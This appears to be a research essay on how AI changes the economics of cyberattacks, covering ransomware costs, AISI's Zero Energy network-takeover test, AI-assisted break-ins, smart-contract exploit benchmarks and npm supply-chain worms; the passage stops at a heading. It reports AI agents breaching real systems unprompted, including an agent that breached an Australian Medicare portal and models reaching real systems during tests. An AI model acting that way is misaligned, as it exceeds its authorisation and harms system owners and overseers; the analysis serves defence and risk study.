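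Insurance works less well when many clients have losses at the same time. If 200 of those clients depended on one supplier and an attack on that supplier cost each of them $1 million, the insurer would owe $200 million, or twenty years of expected claims. An AI attacker that could work on hundreds of networks at once would make losses on that scale more likely, even without a shared supplier.

Ransoms are also a poor measure of the harm. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, put the damage from the attack on Jaguar Land Rover at more than $2.5 billion, about three times what all known ransomware victims paid in 2025. Refusing to pay makes future attacks less profitable, but it doesn't undo the disruption to the victim's operations.

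### A simulated company with nobody on guard

Until 2026, a crew needed experienced people to take over a well-defended company network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models could do it alone. Its test, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company has separate networks for general business, management and research. Its protections include security software on each machine and a dedicated computer for administrators.

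The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain control of the research systems. AISI gave them no further instructions and had not deliberately built in a route for them to find. Its earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company did have such a route, and in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that simulation (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)).

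Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

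Most importantly, the test had no security team or AI system responding to signs of an intruder, though automated security software was running. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public versions might refuse the task. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that some Windows protections were off and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

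Other differences from real companies could make real attacks either harder or easier. The simulated network was small, used no cloud services, and had no employees or neglected old systems. The test therefore provides little evidence about attacks on cloud services, which most companies now depend on. But forgotten machines and employees who answer fraudulent calls often make an attacker's work easier. AISI also thought that a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

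### The price of attacking a small company

Cheap break-ins make smaller victims worth attacking. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes two kinds of extortion business. Some groups run cheap, high-volume attacks on medium-sized companies, demand smaller ransoms and get paid more often than average. Others spend heavily on breaking into one large company.

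A criminal can also buy access to a network that someone else has already broken into. According to TodayOnChain, the average price of such access fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, partly because of AI tools.

Suppose a crew pays $439 for access, then spends 200 hours taking over each victim's network and 40 hours negotiating and laundering the money, with labour at $50 an hour. An AI agent could take over the network for $168, the median cost in AISI's test. The table shows the average ransom the crew needs to break even.

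| Who does the work | Cost per victim | Ransom needed if 28% pay | Ransom needed if 5% pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | $12,439 | $44,400 | $249,000 |
| AI takes over the network, people do the rest | $2,607 | $9,300 | $52,000 |
| AI does everything | $607 | $2,200 | $12,000 |

If AI did the work of taking over the victim's network, the crew could profit from attacking a firm that can pay only $10,000. But if the share of victims who pay then fell to 5%, the crew would need $52,000 per ransom, which is more than it needed when people did all the work. Victims' refusal to pay can therefore cancel out a large fall in the cost of attacking them.

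The hours and wages are invented, and the $168 cost of a success comes from a simulation without defenders. Even if nine in ten AI attempts failed and the crew paid for access each time, the cost per victim would be about $8,100, and the crew would need a ransom of about $29,000.

A laboratory prototype suggests that the last step of a ransomware attack costs almost nothing. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes software in which a language model chose a victim's most sensitive files, locked or copied them, and wrote a ransom note that referred to them. One run cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's prices at the time.

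That is a cost estimate, and the experiment ran on isolated machines, so it doesn't show whether criminals work this way. The prototype assumed that the attacker was already on the machine, and it left out spreading through a network, negotiation and payment. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test used about 3,000 times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) as the prototype did. Reaching the valuable machines took far more work than locking the files on one of them.

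### AI in real break-ins

In 2025, AI agents carried out large parts of real attacks. That August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped with the break-ins and analysed the stolen financial records to suggest how much ransom to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

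In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that its AI model Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude's mistakes slowed the spies down, as it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret.

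Anthropic could observe what its own model did, but it inferred that the Chinese state sponsored the campaign. Nobody knows how many of the same organisations the attackers would have broken into without AI.

By autumn 2026, attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. On 24 November, the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had used ready-made AI agent systems, designed for authorised security testing, to break into organisations in several sectors. They ran these systems on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial models.

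The NCSC found that these systems worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned at once from failed attempts and cost little to run on many targets. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might be quieter. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

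The system the NCSC encountered most often was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

Figures from Japan suggest a sudden increase in break-ins. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to the news site Nippon.com. That is nearly eight times the earlier daily rate. AI's involvement in many of these breaches has been inferred from the timing and number of the reports, not directly observed.

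In November, *Cyber chief* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast may already have come true. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting such infrastructure around the world since at least October. The FBI warning does not show that anyone had cut off electricity to a power company's customers, which is much harder than targeting the company.

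It is harder to say how much of the increase AI caused. Noisy attacks are more likely to be counted, so detected attacks may have increased faster than successful ones. Ransomware was also increasing before the autumn. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 6,256 victims in the first half of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier.

### Whether skill was ever the obstacle

Ben Collier and Richard Clayton, who study cybercrime at Edinburgh and Cambridge, argue that most of it is routine. The criminals who stole customer data from the internet provider TalkTalk in 2015 were teenagers using a method known since before they were born, though the company had called them "very smart". TalkTalk was fined a record £400,000 for neglecting basic precautions.

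Collier and Clayton point out that nearly everyone involved benefits from calling an attack sophisticated. The victim avoids blame, the IT department can ask for a bigger budget, the police can explain why they caught nobody, and security companies can sell more products. In their account, new kinds of attack mostly come from academics, security companies and governments rather than criminals. Tool builders package them, and the people who cause most of the harm buy the packages. These buyers succeed mainly through marketing, organisation and persistence.

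Recent ransomware figures support this view. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year. Half traced the attack to malicious email or phishing, and 23% to stolen passwords. Only 18% blamed a software flaw, down 14 percentage points. Verizon found that attackers were getting in through software flaws more often, but it counted all kinds of breaches and its data ended in October 2025.

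Hughes and colleagues suggest another reason why beginners on criminal forums have gained little from AI. New members want companionship and belonging as much as technical knowledge, and a chatbot that teaches hacking provides only the knowledge. They also considered two ways AI might change cybercrime. In "vibercrime", chatbots help more people to start but leave the business much as it was. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person uses packaged software to do the work of a criminal gang.

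The autumn 2026 evidence fits the sceptics' description of how crime works, because attackers used packages that other people had built and did not need new weaknesses. This is less reassuring than it may seem. If most break-ins need little skill, lack of skill was not what kept their number down. Tedious work was a more important limit, and AI agents are good at it. Collier and Clayton themselves observed that criminals who automated their routine administration gained a huge advantage over rivals.

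The packaged systems also look like an early step towards the Stand-Alone Complex, though nobody has shown that they can negotiate ransoms and launder the proceeds. In AISI's test, the models went beyond routine work by devising new techniques when known ones failed. That skill would matter most to criminals who want to break into well-defended companies.

### Intruders that nobody can arrest

The threat of arrest has always been uneven. Collier and Clayton describe a schoolboy in Lincolnshire who set up a fake gift-voucher website in 2020. The police found 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000. The court sentenced him to 150 hours of unpaid work and found that he had gained more than £2.1 million, mainly because his cryptocurrency had risen in value. Some criminal groups are safer from arrest than he was because their governments tolerate them as long as they attack other countries.

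Police can still make a group's business harder. LockBit accounted for 44% of ransomware incidents worldwide in 2022, according to a figure that Raz and colleagues cite. After police took LockBit down, everyone could see that its promises to delete data were worthless. But other criminals took its place. Chainalysis counted 85 active groups in 2025, and "lone wolf" attackers were the largest category in Coveware's cases for the second quarter of 2026, at 17%.

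AI agents could weaken deterrence further by replacing accomplices who might be caught or talk. A lone criminal would still risk being caught when moving the money.

Some recent break-ins had no criminal behind them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to the magazine Information Age.

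Most of the protections in this section have no effect on such an agent. The agent had no ransom to collect, so victims' refusal to pay and the difficulty of laundering money did not matter, and the threat of prison could not deter it. The remaining protections were the portal's own security and whatever supervision OpenAI applied.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In March, Hughes and colleagues had compared scenarios of AI breaking out and taking over critical systems to science fiction. The summer's incidents were much less dramatic than that. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, so the usual precautions against human thieves would have stopped them too.

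An AI company's stray agent is in one respect easier to deal with than a ransomware gang. The company has an address, money and a reputation, so a court or regulator can make it pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to prevent another incident. This works only if the victim discovers the break-in, and an agent that leaves no ransom note may go unnoticed unless the company running it looks for such incidents and reports them.

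### Who gains more from AI

The NCSC has argued that defenders keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems. But in September 2026 Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that AI would help attackers more, at least in the short term.

One of his reasons is that an attacker's software can check whether it has succeeded. An exploit either works or fails, so an AI agent can keep trying until one works. Defenders often have no such signal, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an unnoticed intruder. A failed attempt also does an attacker little harm, while a defender who blocks the wrong connection can stop the company from working. Chismon observed that a board would see little difference between an outage caused by an attacker and one caused by a defender, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone".

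This argument is much stronger for some defensive actions than for others. Suppose an AI system raises 100 alarms a year, of which two are real, and each real break-in would cost $500,000 if nobody stopped it. Acting on every alarm would prevent $1 million in losses. Disconnecting a laptop each time, at $200, would cost $20,000 a year, so the company should let the AI act by itself. Shutting down the ordering system each time, at $50,000, would cost $5 million, so a person should check each alarm first. The NCSC likewise advises organisations to consider how much an automated action would affect and whether they can reverse it.

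AI can also help defenders before anyone attacks. In a two-week exercise, AISI had several models search a test copy of its own research platform for security mistakes, and its staff found and fixed several real ones. Nothing stopped working if a model was wrong, because the models searched a copy and people reviewed their findings.

The NCSC called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours. Exposing fewer systems gives any attacker, however fast, fewer places to start, so it does not depend on defenders reacting quickly.

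Smaller organisations struggle most with the second. Companies with 11 to 1,000 employees made up more than half of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, and many companies of that size have nobody watching the network at night. A noisy AI agent that needs 15 hours could start on a Friday evening and finish before anyone returned to work.

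## Smart contracts, where payments cannot be reversed

A *smart contract* is a program that holds money and pays it out by its own rules, with no employee approving the payments. It runs on a *blockchain*, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. An intruder in a company's network still has to turn that access into money, but a thief who exploits a flaw in a smart contract can take the money directly.

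Suppose a lending contract lets anyone who deposits $150 of one cryptocurrency borrow $100 of another. The contract's code releases the deposit when the borrower repays, and sells it if its value falls too far. If a mistake in the code lets someone borrow $100,000 against the same $150, the contract pays that out too. In November 2025, an attacker used a rounding error in Balancer, a trading service built on smart contracts, to take more than $120 million of other users' money.

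These services are called decentralised finance, or DeFi. They hold more than $111 billion, according to *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025).

Smart contracts lack most of the protections that keep losses from cards and bank accounts tolerable. The code is usually public, so an attacker can practise on a private copy without anyone noticing. Payments become final within minutes, there are no chargebacks, and no bank has to refund the victim. The thief doesn't need a money mule, because anyone can open a blockchain account without identification, though laundering a large sum is still hard. Smart contracts therefore give some idea of how much attackers can earn when the quality of the code is almost the only defence.

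### Stolen keys cost more than bad code

Thieves took $8.74 billion in cryptocurrency in 2026 up to early November, compared with $2.51 billion in all of 2025, according to *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026). The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* gives a higher total for 2025, $3.4 billion from 656 incidents.

Thieves stole most of the money lost in 2026 without exploiting flaws in contracts. On 29 October, they took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That was 73% of the year's losses up to then. *Binance halts trading after biggest-ever crypto hack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the exchange's initial investigation pointed to one engineer's compromised laptop. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* attributes the theft to the North Korean group that the FBI blames for stealing $1.5 billion from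 the exchange Bybit in 2025.

Excluding each year's largest theft, losses still rose from about $1 billion to $2.4 billion. But stolen keys, the secret codes that authorise payments, account for much of these remaining losses too. Whale Alert's *DeFi losses hit $1.3 billion in 2026* (2026) describes a shift during the year from contract bugs to stolen keys, deception and faulty checks on transfers between blockchains. The security company CertiK counted $268.2 million in losses for November, of which $207.6 million came from 11 breaches of wallets, where owners keep their keys (Rivas (2026), *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*).

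Attacks on DeFi have also become more frequent. A news digest published with Decrypt's *North Korean Hackers Have Stolen $6 Billion in Crypto* says there were about 70 in the second quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far, with $746 million stolen. Two thefts in April made up $577 million of that, so the others averaged about $2.5 million. These figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

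Losses on this scale may well be intolerable. The investment firm ARK found that the year's thefts exceeded the $5.6 billion it expected blockchain services to earn in all of 2026 (Basis Desk, *Crypto Hacks Reach $8.7B in 2026, Outpacing Revenue*, 2026). Since 2017, thieves have taken 57 cents for every dollar these services earned. American debit-card fraud, by comparison, comes to about 24 cents for every dollar that banks earn in card fees.

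ARK's comparison for 2026 probably overstates the problem, because it includes the theft from Binance but presumably leaves out most of what Binance earns. Without that theft, the year's losses would be about 42 cents per dollar.

### AI agents that search contracts for money

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, tested AI models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, they gave an AI agent the code, a private copy of the blockchain from the time of the attack, and an hour to make a profit. Together, ten models succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

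The models might have read about some of these attacks in training, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Three models succeeded on 19 of them (56%), for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, AI agents had exploited 2% of them, for about $5,000. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the takings, so the dollar figures depend on very few cases.

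Models also differed in how much they made from the same flaw. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus also looked for other victims of the flaw.

The researchers then searched for flaws that nobody had reported. Out of 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months, they chose 2,849 that had public code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available in the markets for their tokens. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw.

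The researchers could not reach either contract's developer. In one case, an anonymous volunteer removed the money at risk and returned it to its owners. In the other, a real attacker independently found the same flaw and took about $1,000 four days after the AI discovered it.

Gervais and Zhou had built a similar system earlier in 2025. It tests each attempt on a copy of the blockchain and uses the result to revise the next one, up to five times. Across six models, it reproduced 26 of 36 past attacks and took $9.33 million in simulation. The strongest model, o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of runs at an average cost of $3.59 a run. The cheapest models succeeded in 15% to 18% of runs at a few cents a run. They cost far less per success but missed most of the harder flaws.

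A larger test, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026), drew on 541 real incidents. In simulation, an agent using GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million from 200 of them, at a cost of $2.39 per case. The best score was 43.7% for exploiting flaws but only 23.4% for repairing them.

An earlier benchmark of 120 flaws, EVMBench, gave a different impression of repair. Its makers concluded that the main difficulty was finding flaws rather than fixing them, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026). The two benchmarks use different flaws and may grade repairs differently. Repair is also harder in practice than in a test, because developers often cannot change a running contract unless they built in a way to replace its code.

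### What simulated money leaves out

These simulations are more realistic than most laboratory tests of hacking, because the agents attack an exact copy of a real contract and the money around it at a particular moment. An exploit that works on the copy would probably have worked on the original at that moment.

Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the agents could keep the money. The agents had no rivals, nobody froze their takings and they had nothing to launder. Each agent also started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, far more than most criminals could raise. Some services lend large sums for the length of a single transaction, which reduces the need for capital but doesn't always remove it.

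Simulated takings can also be lower than real losses. Gervais and Zhou's system took $8.6 million from a contract that had actually lost $40.8 million, and about $10,000 from another that had lost $8.6 million. They designed the system to find exploits, not to maximize the amount taken.

A real attacker has to search many sound contracts to find a flawed one, so results from contracts already known to be flawed, such as the $550.1 million, can't show whether attacks are profitable. The search of 2,849 new contracts is more informative, although it found only two flaws.

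Xiao and colleagues write that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 on their own. That claim applies only to flaws in contracts, because their benchmark leaves out stolen keys and deception, which caused the largest losses.

### When a search pays

An attacker who searches unknown contracts makes money on average if

hit rate × average takings > cost of one scan

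The hit rate is the share of scans that produce a working exploit. If one scan in 1,000 succeeds and each scan costs $2, the attacker spends $2,000 per success, so the average exploit must bring in more than $2,000 to make a profit.

| Hit rate | Takings needed at $2 a scan | Takings needed at 20 cents a scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $200 | $20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

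GPT-5's search was barely profitable. It found one exploitable flaw per 1,425 contracts and took an average of $1,847 from each flaw. That comes to $1.30 per contract, 8 cents more than the scan cost. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 in October but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. At the June value, the same search would have brought in about $7 per contract.

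Cheaper scans expose contracts that hold too little money to have interested a skilled attacker before. Old contracts are also at risk, since a forgotten program costs the same to scan as any other. The digest published with Decrypt's article mentions a theft of about $1.34 million from a program that the exchange Raydium had already phased out.

Competition limits what attackers earn, as it does with password theft. If ten attackers scan the same contracts and only the first to find a flaw gets the money, each can expect a tenth of the total. If each scan costs $2 and one in 1,000 finds a flaw, a flaw would have to yield $20,000 on average for them to break even. The contract's users would lose the same amount whichever attacker found the flaw first.

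### Attackers break even sooner than bounty hunters

Defenders can run the same scans, but Gervais and Zhou calculate that exploits must be worth more for defenders to break even. If one contract in 1,000 has a suitable flaw, attackers break even when exploits are worth $6,000, and defenders when they are worth $60,000. This tenfold gap would be expected if defenders earned a reward, or *bounty*, of a tenth of the money they saved.

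The gap matters for outsiders who search other people's contracts for bounties. A developer who checks a contract before releasing it protects all the money it will hold, and can do so before any attacker sees the code. If the contract will hold $100,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that would lose it all, a $2 scan that could find the flaw prevents an average loss of $100. But the money usually belongs to users, so a careless or anonymous developer may not bother to spend even $2.

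Defenders also have to search early. Gervais and Zhou estimated how often their system would have found a flaw before the real attacker used it. With o3-pro, the chance was 46.5% if the search began as soon as the flaw appeared, 27% if it began a day later and 21% after a week. Their summary gives a steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but only the second range counts the cases where the system fails to find an exploit.

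Those estimates rely on how slowly attackers worked in the past. Half of the flaws whose lifetime the researchers could measure had gone unexploited for more than 24 days. If attackers also scan every new contract on the day it appears, defenders will have much less time, and checking contracts before release will matter more than searching them afterwards.

### Rebuilding what banks provide

Blockchains have no chargebacks, so their users have built substitutes. The oldest is the audit, in which experts read the code before release. Gervais and Zhou call human auditors thorough but slow. AI could make basic audits affordable for small projects, but if an audit misses a flaw and attackers exploit it, the victims don't get their money back.

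Bounties reward people who report flaws, but some victims also offer them to thieves. Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service, offered 10% for the return of $12 million stolen from it and threatened to involve the police (White, *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*). A thief who expects to keep far more than 10% and does not fear arrest has little reason to accept. Chainflip had taken unusual precautions with its signing key. It replaced the key every three days and required 100 of its 150 operators to take part in payments, yet the thief's transaction still carried a valid signature.

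A withdrawal delay resembles a bank's hold on a suspicious payment. Suppose users take $10 million a day out of a contract that makes each withdrawal wait 24 hours. About $10 million is always waiting, which at 5% interest costs users $500,000 a year in lost interest. If the contract has a 10% chance each year of losing $20 million to theft, and the delay lets its operators stop nine thefts in ten, the delay prevents an average of $1.8 million in losses a year.

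A faster attacker gains little, as with a held bank payment. But the delay prevents a theft only if somebody notices it during those 24 hours and the flaw doesn't let the thief skip the delay. Delays also rule out some honest uses, such as borrowing from one contract and repaying through another in a single transaction.

Operators can also pause a contract or a whole service. An attacker took about $990,000 through a bridge (a service that moves money between blockchains) run by the network Cyber. In response, two South Korean exchanges suspended deposits and withdrawals of Cyber's currency, according to White's *Cyber bridge exploited for almost $1 million*. A pause can limit the damage from a theft that takes several steps, but it also locks out every honest user, and it comes too late if the thief empties the contract in one transaction.

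An intervention in 2022 was more successful. Matthews (2026) reports in *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* that a hacker created about $570 million of BNB, Binance's currency, but got away with only about $115 million after the platform stepped in.

### Freezing the money

Two stablecoin issuers froze part of the money stolen from Binance. The thieves had taken most of the money in about 20 minutes. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, froze $971 million of it 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze another $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The thieves kept about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer that could freeze them.

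These freezes worked because the thieves still held so many stablecoins 40 minutes later. The Chainflip thief immediately exchanged stablecoins for ether, and an AI agent could do the same within seconds. Exchanging $12 million this way is easy, but $1.8 billion is much harder because selling so much at once would push the price down sharply. Faster attackers are therefore likely to defeat freezes in small and medium-sized thefts before the largest ones.

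Some networks can go further and move money without the owner's key. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, moved part of the money stolen from Binance this way. By 5 November, the council and the stablecoin issuers had frozen or seized about 44% of the stolen money (Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026)).

Reversing a theft across a whole blockchain requires wider agreement. In 2016, most Ethereum users accepted a change that undid the theft of roughly $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO. Those who objected kept using the old record, which split Ethereum into two separate currencies. Few victims could persuade a whole network to make such a change.

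Many of these measures reinvent protections that banks already have. They also require users to trust a company or committee that can block their money, which cryptocurrency was supposed to make unnecessary. An attacker who stole the power to pause, freeze or move funds could misuse it, as the thieves at Binance did with the power to approve withdrawals.

These measures don't recreate a reliable rule about who pays. Binance promised to cover all the losses from the theft it suffered. A trader told Sabin that the company was large enough to do so, but that the same theft would have been "catastrophic" for any other crypto business. Users of a small contract with an anonymous developer may have nobody to ask for a refund. British banks improved their controls when they had to pay for scams, but this pressure doesn't work on a developer nobody can find.

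Even when stolen money is frozen, it doesn't go straight back to the victims. In November, the United States went to court over $1.1 billion in Circle's stablecoin linked to the Binance theft. *Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026) describes the question of who should receive it as complicated. By contrast, a cardholder who disputes a $100 purchase usually gets a refund without going to court.

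## App stores, package registries and other familiar safe routes

Most people have never lost money in a smart contract because they have never put any into one. Even many cryptocurrency owners just hold it, as a commenter notes in the LessWrong discussion *What can we learn from insecure domains?* Another commenter argues more generally that insecure systems stay usable because people have "charted known paths" through them, and anyone who keeps to those paths has only a small chance of loss.

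The post's author doubted that people could have learned this by trial and error, because many of the mistakes can't be undone, such as sending cryptocurrency to the wrong address. Yet people type their card numbers into unfamiliar websites and receive what they ordered. On a known path, however, other people may have already made the mistakes. A person who installs a popular app benefits from whatever went wrong for earlier users.

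### How a route becomes safe

Suppose one user in 1,000 notices that an app is harmful and reports it, and the app store removes it after the first report. The chance of at least one report after n installs is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 63% after 1,000 installs and 99% after 5,000. If a million people would otherwise have installed the app, almost all of them avoid it. A criminal who sends the same app directly to 20 people has a 98% chance that none of them reports it.

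The first users are still harmed, and an app that behaves well until it has a million users gives no early warning. The store also has to act on the report by removing the app for everyone and banning its developer.

A banned developer can return under a new name, but it takes time to earn downloads, ratings and a history again. Defaults keep most people on the safe route even if they know nothing about these checks. Android phones, for example, install apps only from Google's official store, Google Play, unless the owner allows other sources.

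### Inside and outside the official app store

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) measured the difference on 12 million Android devices from June to September 2019. The devices belonged to customers of a security company who had agreed to share their data. The researchers counted an app as unwanted if it was malware or a milder nuisance, such as abusive advertising.

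| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of its apps that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87% | 67% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Web downloads | under 0.1% | not given | 3.8% |

Apps from other stores were about five times as likely to be unwanted as apps from Google Play. The shares of installs suggest a smaller difference, with an install from another store about 2.4 times as risky, probably because this comparison counts installs rather than apps. Amazon's store was almost as safe as Google's, while some others carried up to 19 times the risk.

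Google gives much larger figures. Google (2025) reported over 50 times more malware from internet downloads than on Google Play, and Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the difference at over 90 times. The later announcement doesn't explain how Google counted, and in it Google defends a new rule that makes outside apps harder to install. Google's 2018 figure is closer to the independent one. That year, Google found harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play, and eight times as often on devices that also used other sources.

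Screening probably explains only part of any such gap, because people who look for pirated games or follow a scammer's link take risks that other users avoid.

In 2025, Google kept 1.75 million apps off Google Play for breaking its rules and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. Google banned 333,000 accounts in 2023, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. The drop in bans could mean that fewer criminals are trying or that Google is catching fewer of them.

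Some malicious apps do get into app stores. The German news site heise online reports that 77 apps on Google Play turned out in August 2025 to contain banking trojans, which steal from people's bank accounts. The apps had 19 million installs, an average of about 250,000 each, so early users had not exposed them.

### Trust in ready-made code

Package registries are software developers' version of the app store. Most software contains ready-made code, which developers download as *packages* from a registry such as npm, for the programming language JavaScript, or PyPI, for Python. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can publish a package and that neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Since July 2026, however, npm has scanned new packages automatically.

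Developers therefore trust a package mostly because many other projects already use it, and they may then accept each new version automatically. Packages also rely on other packages, so developers often depend on code they have never heard of. The npm package keyv, for example, has 154 million downloads a week, and 1,703 other packages use it, according to the Russian report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026).

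Whoever controls such a package can reach all of its users with one new version. An attacker can get that control by earning the maintainer's trust or stealing the maintainer's account.

### Two years of good conduct

The best-known attempt to earn that trust involved xz, a file-compression program that many versions of Linux include. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement in October 2021, and many useful ones followed. Lasse Collin, who ran xz as an unpaid hobby, was struggling to keep up, partly because of long-term mental health problems.

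In spring 2022, two people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began complaining about slow progress and urging Collin to hand over the project. Their email addresses appear almost nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks both were probably fake identities. By the end of the year, Jia Tan could add code without Collin's approval. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in xz that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

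Another developer, Andres Freund, reported the backdoor on 28 March, about five weeks after its release. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux. The attacker had spent 28 months earning a reputation and lost it before the backdoor reached most of the intended computers.

This attack took a long time and a lot of effort, and its reach was limited because new code is usually tried on test versions first. But the discovery was partly luck. It shows only that one such attacker failed, and nobody knows how many projects have an attacker like Jia Tan who has not yet been caught.

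### Stealing a reputation in minutes

Since 2025, attackers on npm have found it much faster to steal reputations than to build them. In September that year, a *worm* (malware that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud stole developers' passwords and access keys, then used them to add itself to other packages those developers could publish. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, counted over 500 infected packages (*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, 2025).

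People noticed the attack quickly. VerSprite's *NPM Supply Chain Attack* dates the first infected package to 14 September and the public warning to the next day. But the number of packages known to be infected rose from over 180 on 16 September to over 500 two days later. Some of that rise may be due to investigators finding older infections.

A second wave of the Shai-Hulud attack in November infected about 640 npm packages. The malware also erased files on machines it could not spread from, according to SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New ‘Shai-Hulud’ Supply Chain Attack*. CyberScoop reports that the uploads began on a Friday and a researcher discovered them late on Sunday.

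Later attacks were faster still. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files within six minutes, and by the end of the day Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found 169 infected npm packages. The next day somebody released the worm's source code, and copycats followed. In August, a worm called ChainDrop infected over 400 packages that together had two billion installs a month (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that the security company Aikido counted at least 868 infected packages.

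Early discovery can limit how much attackers earn. When attackers took over one npm developer's account in early September 2025, people noticed within hours, and the attackers' cryptocurrency wallets held only a couple of hundred dollars, according to Decipher (2025). Victims of the worms still had to replace every password and key that might have leaked, even if nobody had used it.

Obscure packages get less attention. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who had been publishing malicious packages since August 2023. The eight packages averaged 5,000 downloads each, too few for users to give each other much warning.

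These worms needed little help from AI. Palo Alto Networks concluded that an AI model had written the first one's malicious script, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but the worms spread quickly because of ordinary automation and because the stolen accounts were already trusted.

### Making new code wait

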